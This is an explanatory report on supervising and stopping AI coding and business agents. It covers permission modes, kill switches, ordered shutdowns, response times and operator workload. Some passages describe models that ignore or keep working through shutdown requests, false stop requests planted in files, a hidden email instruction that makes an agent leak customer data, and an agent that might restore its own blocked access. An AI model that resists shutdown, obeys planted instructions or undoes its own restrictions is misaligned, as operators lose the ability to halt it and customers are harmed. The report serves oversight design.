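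These figures are invented, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or the spread of errors in a real deployment. They also assume that a review removes all the harm, although reviewers miss things. Their formula is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for setting a precise level.

They also apply Gordon and Loeb's result from research on security spending, which holds that protection should cost no more than about 37% of the expected loss. The shop's supposed optimum exceeds this limit, because the shop would spend $3,000 on reviews, half of the $6,000 it would lose without any. The two results make different assumptions about how quickly spending reduces harm, and there are no measurements to choose between them.

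Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate level for each class of action, limited by the number of available reviewers. Where the law requires a person to decide, *a* must be 0 regardless of cost.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Coding agents turn these choices into settings. Claude Code has six main permission modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
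|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Manual | Mostly reading | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working directory | The user decides |
| Auto | Reading, most file edits in the working directory, and actions that a second model approves | Claude Code blocks them or, in some cases, asks the user |
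| Don't ask | Actions that need no approval in manual mode, and any approved beforehand | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home directory, still prompt the user or fail |

The "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes both let an agent work without waiting for anyone. "Don't ask" is much safer for an unattended agent because it blocks any action that nobody has considered beforehand, while "bypass permissions" runs it.

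Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and current versions start in it on nearly all of them. Suppose the shop's agent runs in this mode and requests a shell command that deletes the duplicates. Claude Code handles the request in a fixed order:

1. It compares the command with the rules that the user and the company have written. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any code.
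2. If no rule applies, read-only actions and file edits in the working directory run at once. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, do not.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the second model that reviews actions. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the results of earlier tool calls. Instructions hidden in a web page therefore can't reach it directly.
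4. If the classifier approves, the command runs. If it blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user. If no verdict arrives, the command does not run.

The deletion would reach the classifier at the third step. By default, the classifier blocks production migrations, mass deletion from cloud storage and the removal of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. It would probably block the shop's command, because "clean up the duplicates" does not name the records to delete. The operator could clear many such blocks with a specific message. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" does not permit an agent to overwrite the history of a shared code repository unless the user names the branch. The permission normally covers one action.

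The operator can also add a restriction in conversation, such as "don't delete anything until I've looked". The classifier enforces it until the operator lifts it, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the restriction can be lost in a long session, like any other early instruction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

The classifier cannot approve some actions, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls "hard denies". They include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denies, and the shop could add one for permanently deleting customer records.

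Claude Code has a separate safeguard for commands that would delete critical directories, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, it asks the user for approval and waits two minutes. If nobody answers, it refuses the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind without asking.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can't change either threshold. If nobody is available to ask, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. The three-block rule is therefore not a kill switch, because an unattended agent can try other approaches after reaching the limit.

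### Permission modes in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what it can do and when it needs approval. The first setting defines the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent works. In "read-only" mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write" mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the workspace. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the restrictions. A second setting determines when the agent must ask to go beyond the sandbox, and a third determines whether a person or another agent answers.

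OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the option of having another agent answer approval requests. The reviewer reads a short record of the session and the exact request, then approves or denies it with a reason. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user, rather than seek the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. This is stricter than Claude Code's response in unattended runs, where the agent continues.

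A user can override a denial for one retry of the same action, but the reviewer checks the request again. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not allow users to override that type of denial. The software gives a company's policy precedence over an individual user's.

Auto-review examines only requests to cross a sandbox boundary. If the shop has given the sandbox access to its customer database, a command that deletes 12,000 records may not cross a boundary, in which case auto-review would not examine it. Claude Code's classifier would examine the same command unless an allow rule covered it. To close this gap in Codex, the shop would need to keep the database outside the sandbox or provide a deletion tool that always requires approval.

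### How users loosen the settings

Employees may relax the cautious mode their company chose. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

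A deployer cannot assume that "manual mode" means a person sees every command. In Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, but the figures do not separate those from ordinary computers, so they do not show how many sessions were dangerous. The 62% also includes people who clicked only once.

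Switching from auto to manual mode can reduce the checks on some actions. Auto mode suspends a rule that allows all Python programs, but Claude Code restores the rule when the user leaves auto mode. Python programs then run without review by the classifier or the user. An operator who switches to manual mode because the agent is behaving strangely could remove a safeguard without noticing.

Anthropic addresses these habits with auto mode, which blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's tests. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the shop's deletions probably qualify.

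Administrators can also stop users from loosening the settings. In Claude Code, they can disable bypass mode and auto mode, and the deny rules they set apply in every mode. OpenAI similarly limits its own employees to the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, according to *Running Codex safely*, and its network policy blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

These settings control the agent's software, not the database. An employee could install a different agent and give it the same login. The shop's rules for Claude Code or Codex would not apply to that agent, and only the limits on the login would still hold.

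## How is a running agent stopped?

Claude Code and Codex enforce their settings in their own software, but a company can also stop an agent at the server, the login system, the network or the data centre. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these places intervention levels. At each level, someone has the technical control to carry out a stop, and that party may not be the technology's developer or owner. Each level allows small and large actions. A network administrator can block one address or cut off many, and the hardware's owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

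*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them is only partial. The table applies this idea to an agent like the online shop's and orders the stops from narrowest to broadest.

| Stop | Who has technical control | How far it reaches | What it can fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one tool call | The operator | One action | Other actions in the same step, or another route to the same result |
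| Pause a session | The operator | One task or conversation | Commands that are already running |
| End the process | The operator or whoever runs the server | One running copy of the agent | Jobs in other systems, or a copy that starts elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | The login or database administrator | Every system that checks those credentials | Work that a system has already accepted, and sub-agents with their own logins |
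| Isolate the network | The network or cloud administrator | Everything behind the blocked connection | Actions inside the isolated area, and requests already sent |
| Halt a group of agents | Whoever runs their shared platform | Every agent on the platform | Agents that nobody registered there |
| Shut down the model or its hardware | The model provider or data centre | Everyone who uses that model or machine | Tool calls already issued, and changes already made |

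### Stops that leave work running

Even the narrowest stop, which holds a single action for approval, can fail to hold the other actions requested with it. Agents often request several actions in one step. The shop's agent might ask to delete a record, which needs approval, and to email the customer about it, which does not. An operator would expect both to wait, since otherwise the customer could be told about a deletion that the operator then refuses. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. Five of them have approval gates that act before the tool runs, and in all five the second action ran while the first was waiting.

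Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval gate ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did. The gap therefore matters only when a model puts other actions in the same step as the approval gate. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to test this, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time.

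Ending the process has a similar weakness. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one set-up in which a tool finished its work after the software had reported the cancellation. Joshi built a harness and found the same problem in it (*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. If the shop's 20-second deletion behaved like this, the operator would be told it had been cancelled and still lose the records.

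Revoking credentials does not depend on the agent's software, but it may take several steps. With Okta, a service that manages logins, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. This stops the agent from obtaining new tokens, the digital passes it presents to other systems, but a token it already holds may keep working until it expires. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*, an administrator can disable a single agent or a blueprint, the template for a set of agents.

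Broad stops save the time needed to find the right agent, but they also interrupt healthy work. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a switch that rejects every tool call through an organisation's gateway, whether from an agent or a person, so staff using that gateway to repair a database would lose access too. A model provider's stop can reach much further. Perez recounts that the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

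Shutting down an agent's hardware is difficult mainly when the machines are numerous and far apart. Michael Vermeer of RAND, whom Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?* in September 2026, says that a local cut-off is probably trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests chips that run only while they keep receiving a signal from the authorities. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs that show investigators what the agent did, while leaving its changes to other systems in place.

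### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, works at a gateway between agents and the models they use. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that a company must apply two policies to each model proxy, which passes agents' requests to a model. One policy checks for suspicious behaviour, such as leaks of personal data, and flags the agent. The other blocks the agent, but only after a person has reviewed the flag and confirmed a quarantine. To end the quarantine, a person selects "Restore Model Access". The system logs both the quarantine and the restoration.

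The block works only if the company has registered each agent and given it an identity that the company's login system can verify. The product also requires gateways that the customer manages. The blocking policy compares identities character for character and works only at proxies where someone has applied it. If the shop's agent used a second, unprotected proxy, the quarantine would not cut off that route.

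MuleSoft claims in its marketing that an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that a quarantine blocks an agent at every proxy at once. It says a soft stop lets work in progress finish, while a hard stop cuts traffic immediately. It also says one command returns the agent to its exact earlier state, so a false alarm interrupts work for only seconds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes MuleSoft's claim that the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". MuleSoft supplies no test results for any of these claims.

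Restoring the agent would be easier for the shop than recovering the deleted records. A quarantine, like any halt, prevents the next deletion, but it doesn't cancel one that the database is already carrying out or restore the records. MuleSoft's example of an emergency is an agent that goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon. Under its documentation, someone would still have to be at work then to confirm the quarantine.

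### Why the switch must lie outside the agent

The model interprets a stop command written into an agent's conversation as it does any other text, so it can misread the command, postpone stopping or carry on. Perez points out that, whatever the model writes, people can stop the software that carries out its requests by closing an account or cutting a connection. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

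Tests have found that some models interfere with their own shutdown, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the results for most models in one prominent experiment may be evidence against widespread resistance. In the newest tests, reported in *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of software tasks and gave each of seven models a tool for checking that a request really came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

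Without the checking tool, failure rates were much higher. Qwen failed to comply in 47.5% of cases on one set of tasks, and Fable 5 in 23%. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model neither stopped nor refused, and in most of those cases it kept working. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

The models that obeyed stop requests most readily also tended to be the easiest to fool with false ones. Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files and query results, where an attacker might put them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Telling a model to obey every stop request therefore gives strangers a way to halt it. A switch outside the model avoids this trade-off, because the system can check who is pressing it and the model doesn't decide whether to stop.

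Most models nearly always stopped when they could verify the request, so these results do not support TechTarget's claim that an agent that can ignore a kill switch will do so. They also do not show that an agent would leave the switch alone, because Biyani and colleagues tested only how agents respond to a request, not whether they would try to prevent one. Even a 1% failure rate is reason enough for a deployer to use an external switch, because an agent may ignore instructions in the same cases in which it has gone wrong.

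The switch must also lie outside the agent's permissions. If the shop's agent has an administrator's login, it may be able to change the list of blocked agents or restore its own access, perhaps while trying to fix what looks like a technical fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build stops as system-level privileges, ranging from slowing an agent down to ending it. TechTarget adds that an agent should fall back to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the switch. Otherwise, if the network connection broke, the agent would keep running and the operator could not reach it.

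### Sub-agents, queued jobs and unlisted copies

Work that an agent has handed to other systems may continue after the agent is stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which the controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the agent has already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with another provider. A worker program later picks up the message and completes the action.

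Sub-agents create the same problem when they hold their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. This would settle who had the right to act, but the database would still have to check each credential when it is used. Revoking everything below an agent can also stop work that someone else authorized. If the shop's sub-agent also sends notices for the warehouse, that work should continue under the warehouse's authority.

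Zhu and Wang propose two measures for stopping a running agent. The system that issues permissions stops issuing any under the withdrawn authority, and each service that can cause a lasting effect adds a fence, which is a check that rejects further actions relying on that authority. In a small set of simulated tests, cancellation alone did not stop a scheduled action, and neither did withdrawing the authority without a fence. With both measures, the services rejected the action, even after a restart.

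In practice, an administrator may have to clear the queue by hand. For its agents, ServiceNow instructs administrators to cancel jobs stuck in progress and then deactivate the trigger, so that the agent does not start again during the investigation. The shop would likewise have to deactivate a nightly schedule.

Unlisted copies are harder to stop because no one knows where to send the command. An employee may have started a second agent on a laptop, or an old test version may still be running on a rented server. A product that blocks registered identities will not find these copies. Changing the database login's password stops any copy that relies on it, listed or not, but a copy with a different login keeps running. The shop should therefore check the database's record of who is connected as well as its own list of agents.

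### Stopping a migration in the right order

Cutting a chemical plant's power can release toxic gas. As Perez explains, operators instead follow a set sequence that brings the plant to a safe state. Stopping an agent that is changing a database requires similar care. Suppose the shop's agent is moving 12,000 customer records to a new table in 24 batches of 500. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. A sub-agent adds a notice for each customer to an email queue. During the tenth batch, the operator notices that the agent is swapping delivery and billing addresses.

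CSET's analysis suggests what the shop should ask before it acts: where the incident comes from, which stop is the least disruptive that will work, who controls it, and how they will verify the result. Here the source is one agent with one sub-agent, so nobody needs to shut down the whole database. The operator and the database administrator could proceed as follows:

1. The operator pauses the session and turns off the nightly schedule. This should prevent new batches and new sub-agents from starting.
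2. The administrator blocks changes from the agent's and sub-agent's logins and holds the email queue. Any job that has escaped the pause now meets a fence.
3. The administrator closes the agent's open database connections. The database undoes the unfinished tenth batch, and the first nine remain.
4. The operator saves the logs and lists every job that the agent started, then cancels those that have not run.
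5. The operator ends the agent's and sub-agent's processes, and the administrator revokes their remaining tokens.
6. Both check that the work has stopped before anyone begins repairs.

Ending the process first would be quicker, but it could destroy the list of outstanding jobs while the emails kept going out. The third step also relies on the transactions. Without them, closing the connection could leave some customers in both tables and others in neither, so it might be safer to let the tenth batch finish. If the agent is destroying records that the shop can't restore, the administrator should change the order, block the login immediately and accept some disorder.

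The check needs evidence from outside the agent. The database should list no open connections from either login, the number of moved records should stay at 4,500, and a harmless test change with the old login should fail. The count is the weakest of these signs, because a delayed job can leave it unchanged for hours. Zhu and Wang allow three results: the work has stopped, it has not stopped, or nobody can tell. If the email provider cannot report whether it has accepted messages for later delivery, nobody can tell whether the email work has stopped, even after a period of silence.

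Rollback comes next. The nine finished batches contain 4,500 customers with swapped addresses. Restoring last night's backup of the whole database would correct the addresses but erase today's orders. The shop would do better to restore only the old addresses and reapply any changes customers have made since the backup. The notices already sent can't be recalled, so those customers need a correction. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for this repair as well as for the halt.

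Restarting the agent can cause further damage. Khan found that when a LangGraph run resumed after an approval pause, it repeated an action it had completed before the pause, which could send each customer a second email. Joshi's harness records each action that changes something before running it. After a crash, the harness marks any unfinished action "outcome unknown, check before repeating", an instruction for the agent to check the database before retrying the batch.

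### A needless stop or a late one

An operator who sees a warning rarely knows whether it is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the extra loss from stopping too late. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C from false alarms, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a pause costs the shop $50 in lost work, and waiting for certainty would let 120 more records go wrong at $20 each, or $2,400. The operator should pause if the chance of trouble is above about 2%. A hard stop with a day of repairs might cost $1,200, which raises the threshold to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap pause is useful. The operator can use it on a suspicion and keep the hard stop for stronger evidence.

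A late stop is often much worse than a needless one, but not always. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity returns only over days. Broad stops also affect people unconnected to the incident, so Feldgoise and colleagues say that how much disruption a stop may justifiably cause depends on the extent of the incident. The formula also omits the alert fatigue caused by frequent false alarms.

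People can fail to use even a simple emergency stop. Perez describes a man who became trapped on a Boston escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the emergency button, and he later died. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

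Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority. The sample is not representative, because it includes only reported harm. It still suggests that giving an operator permission to stop an agent is of little use if nobody has built the means to do so.

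The shop can run a drill to check whether its stop works. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent outside live operations, and TechTarget recommends drills that measure the response time and confirm that the credentials no longer work. A drill on a copy of the customer database would also replace the invented $50 and $1,200 with real costs. The shop could then decide which warnings justify a pause and which justify a hard stop, so that the operator doesn't have to work it out while the agent is running.

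## How much time does a person have, and how fast do people respond?

A drill gives the shop a single response time, which is the sum of several delays with different causes. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction and starts sending customers' details to an outside address. The table divides a 15-minute response to this incident into six stages, with invented average times.

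| Stage | What happens at the shop | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software registers unusual traffic to an outside address | 3 minutes |
| Alert | A message reaches the operator, who sees it | 1 minute |
| Assessment | The operator reads the log and works out what the agent is doing | 6 minutes |
| Decision | The operator decides to halt the agent, perhaps after a phone call | 3 minutes |
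| Execution | The operator stops the session and blocks the login | 1 minute |
| Spread | The stop reaches every copy, sub-agent and queued job | 1 minute |

If *R* is the response time and *H* is the time to harm, the intervention succeeds when:

R = detection + alert + assessment + decision + execution + spread < H

A kill switch that worked instantly and reached every copy at once would therefore cut the shop's response time only from 15 minutes to 13. Assessment and decision take nine minutes, so the shop could save more time with a standing rule telling the operator to pause the agent whenever it contacts an unfamiliar address, and to investigate afterwards.

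The operator may also have to repeat some stages. If a sub-agent with its own login keeps sending the data, the operator has to notice that the halt failed, find that login and block it too.

### Slow responses matter more than the average

Suppose the shop holds 20 drills. Twelve take 8 minutes, five take 15, two take 30, and one takes 69 because the operator is at lunch. The average is 15 minutes, but an operator who needs to act within 20 minutes would fail in three of the drills. The useful measure is the probability that the response time R is shorter than the available time H, P(R < H), which here is 85%.

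The time to harm also varies. Suppose half of all leaks finish in 20 minutes and half take four hours. The operator would stop 85% of the fast leaks and all of the slow ones in time, so the overall probability of success is 92.5%. Using only the average leak time of 130 minutes would give 100%, because even the slowest drill was shorter than that. The 92.5% figure assumes that people respond equally quickly to fast and slow leaks, which may be wrong. For example, a fast leak might set off an alert sooner.

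Twenty drills are also a small sample. Even if all 20 met a four-hour deadline, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

### A ten-second deletion and a four-hour leak

Suppose the agent permanently deletes 6,000 customer records in ten seconds, and the shop has no backup. The average response takes 90 times as long as the deletion. Even if detection and alert were instant, the operator could hardly open the log in ten seconds, so the probability of stopping the deletion in time is practically zero. Better training or a clearer dashboard would not change this. The shop has to put an approval gate before the deletion, remove the agent's permission to delete, or lengthen the time to harm by keeping a backup.

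In the leak, the agent sends out the details of 12,000 customers over four hours, or 50 a minute. The response in each of the 20 drills was fast enough to stop it before the end, but nobody can recall details that have already been sent. After 15 minutes the agent has sent the details of 750 customers, and in the slowest drill it would have sent 3,450. The time to harm is four hours for the whole customer list but only moments for the first customer on it. Watching the agent can therefore limit a leak but not prevent one, and whether that is good enough depends on whether the agent is sending email addresses or bank details.

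An action needs an approval gate if it is hard to undo and can do unacceptable harm before a slow response takes effect. The operator can watch an action instead of approving it first if the shop can still reverse it after the slowest plausible response, or if the harm builds up so gradually that the shop could accept a partial loss.

| Action | Time to harm | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting records without a backup | Ten seconds | Approval gate |
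| Deleting records with a backup kept for a week | About a week | Watching |
| Correcting delivery addresses | Until the next parcel collection | Watching, with an hourly cap |
| Sending customer data to a new address | Moments for the first customer | Approval gate |
| Counting records | No harm | None |

At an approval gate, a slow operator delays the work but loses no data, as long as the operator recognises a bad request.

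### How many agents one person can supervise

The 15-minute response depends on the operator being free when the alert arrives, but an operator with several agents may be busy with another one. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

Their calculation starts from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention. In their example, a simple robot travels in the direction that the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time that the user needs to get it going again. If *NT* is the neglect time and *IE* the interaction effort, each robot takes up this share of the user's attention:

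RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot attention demand. The fan-out is its inverse:

FO = 1 / RAD = (NT + IE) / IE

Suppose each of the shop's agents works for 110 minutes before it raises an alert, and the operator needs ten minutes to deal with the alert. One agent takes up a twelfth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 12.

In practice, the operator could probably supervise fewer agents. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one is doing. If the operator needs five extra minutes to recall an agent's task, the fan-out falls from 12 to about eight.

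*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The paper distinguishes between how long a robot can work by itself and how long its user thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the user's estimate grows.

For AI agents, an overestimate is the more worrying error. A robot that meets a tree stops and loses time, but an agent that misunderstands its task may keep deleting data. Neglect time measures how long the work stays productive, not how much damage an unattended agent can do, so a high fan-out doesn't prove that supervision is safe.

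Slowing an agent down can be worthwhile for safety even when it isn't for productivity. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but they consider this a poor trade-off when the goal is speed. For the shop, a cap of one deletion per second would stretch the deletion of 12,000 records from 20 seconds to 3 hours and 20 minutes. If someone responded after the average 15 minutes, the shop would lose 900 records instead of all of them.

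### Alerts in a queue

Fan-out also ignores the fact that alerts can arrive together. Engineers use queueing theory to estimate the delays that result. Suppose that alerts reach one operator at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. Handling times vary but average ten minutes, so the operator can deal with μ = 6 alerts an hour. The average wait before the operator starts on an alert, in hours, is:

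W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

At three alerts an hour, the wait W is 3 / (6 × 3) hours, or 10 minutes. At five alerts an hour, it is 5 / (6 × 1) hours, or 50 minutes. If each agent raises an alert every two hours on average, these rates correspond to six and ten agents. The 15-minute response already includes the ten minutes of handling, which are its assessment, decision and execution stages. The wait is added to those 15 minutes.

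| Agents | Alerts per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over an hour | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 2% | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 31% | 65 minutes |
| 11 | 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes | 56% | 125 minutes |
| 12 | 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

At 12 agents, exactly the fan-out, the operator never catches up. With ten agents, the average response takes 65 minutes, which would let the leaking agent send out the details of 3,250 customers, compared with 750 if the operator were free. A manager might still think this arrangement works, because the operator has one minute in six free.

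The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alerts take less than the average and a few take much longer. It also assumes that the operator handles alerts in the order they arrive, never takes a break and never drops one. If every alert took exactly ten minutes, the average waits would be half as long, at 5 and 25 minutes. The waits would also be shorter if each agent stopped working while its alert was waiting, because a stopped agent would raise no new alerts. Bursts of alerts would make the waits longer, and a faulty update to all ten agents could easily cause a burst.

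With ten agents, adding a second operator to the queue cuts the average wait from 50 minutes to about two. If half of the five alerts an hour were false and the shop could suppress them, the wait would fall to about seven minutes even with one operator. A manager who adds alerts as a precaution may delay the response to the one that matters. Software could put urgent alerts first, but only if it can identify them.

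### How quickly drivers take control of a car

Researchers have measured human response times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Take-over time is the time from a request to take control, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average take-over times from these studies, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

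Conditions made a large difference. The figures below come from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Car requests a take-over, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Request includes sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
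| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

Five or fewer studies compare sound with a visual signal, and five or fewer compare expected with unexpected requests. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of available time by the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over, so a slow response does not prove that people are unable to act faster. The 19.79-second average, for example, comes from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

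The averages probably make drivers look faster than they are, because some people in the studies never responded and researchers left them out. Zhang and colleagues stress that the risk of a crash depends on the slowest responses, not the mean, and say their results can't establish how much time is safe. The means give some idea of the spread, since groups with longer average times also varied more (a correlation of 0.82). According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Eriksson and Stanton recorded non-urgent take-overs lasting between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds and argued that researchers should report the whole distribution.

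Response speed is also a poor measure of response quality. In several of the studies, drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a more recent review, notes that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Drivers' response times in seconds do not carry over to operators of AI agents. A driver sits at the controls of one vehicle, faces a familiar kind of danger and has few possible actions. The shop's operator may be in another room and has to read a log to understand the problem. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. An alert with a sound should work better than a red icon on a dashboard, and an operator who is busy with something else will respond later. The effects of practice and expectation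 also suggest that staff will respond faster in a drill they know about in advance than in a real incident.

### The Uber crash of 2018

A car's computer can use up most of the available time before the person acts. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

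| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | The automated system detects an object |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the woman is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

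The system tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and each time it ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take control. After the delay, the system still did not brake fully, because it could no longer prevent the crash and Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to soften an impact.

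According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. In the driving studies, the average take-over time in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds, so an attentive but somewhat slow driver might also have reacted too late. The actual operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had about one second.

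The Uber operator had completed a three-week training course, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had no reprimands. Yet while the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one.

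The investigators treated the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring by a person who relies on a machine. They cite earlier research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A single crash can't establish how common this is, and watching television at work is unusual. But complacency should also affect people who oversee AI agents. After 300 correct merges in a row, the shop's operator has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so has less reason to check it.

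Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, mainly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking alone prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The shop would make a similar mistake if it removed a limit on the database because an operator was watching the agent.

### Loss of vigilance and practice

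People stop noticing things even when nothing distracts them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential essay on factories and aircraft, cites 1950 research by Mackworth that found even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that people can't monitor a system for rare faults by watching it, so an automatic alarm with a sound must alert them. Someone then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

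The half-hour limit applies most directly to an operator who watches a quiet dashboard while an agent works overnight. A programmer whose agent asks a question every few minutes has plenty to look at and is more likely to suffer from alert fatigue.

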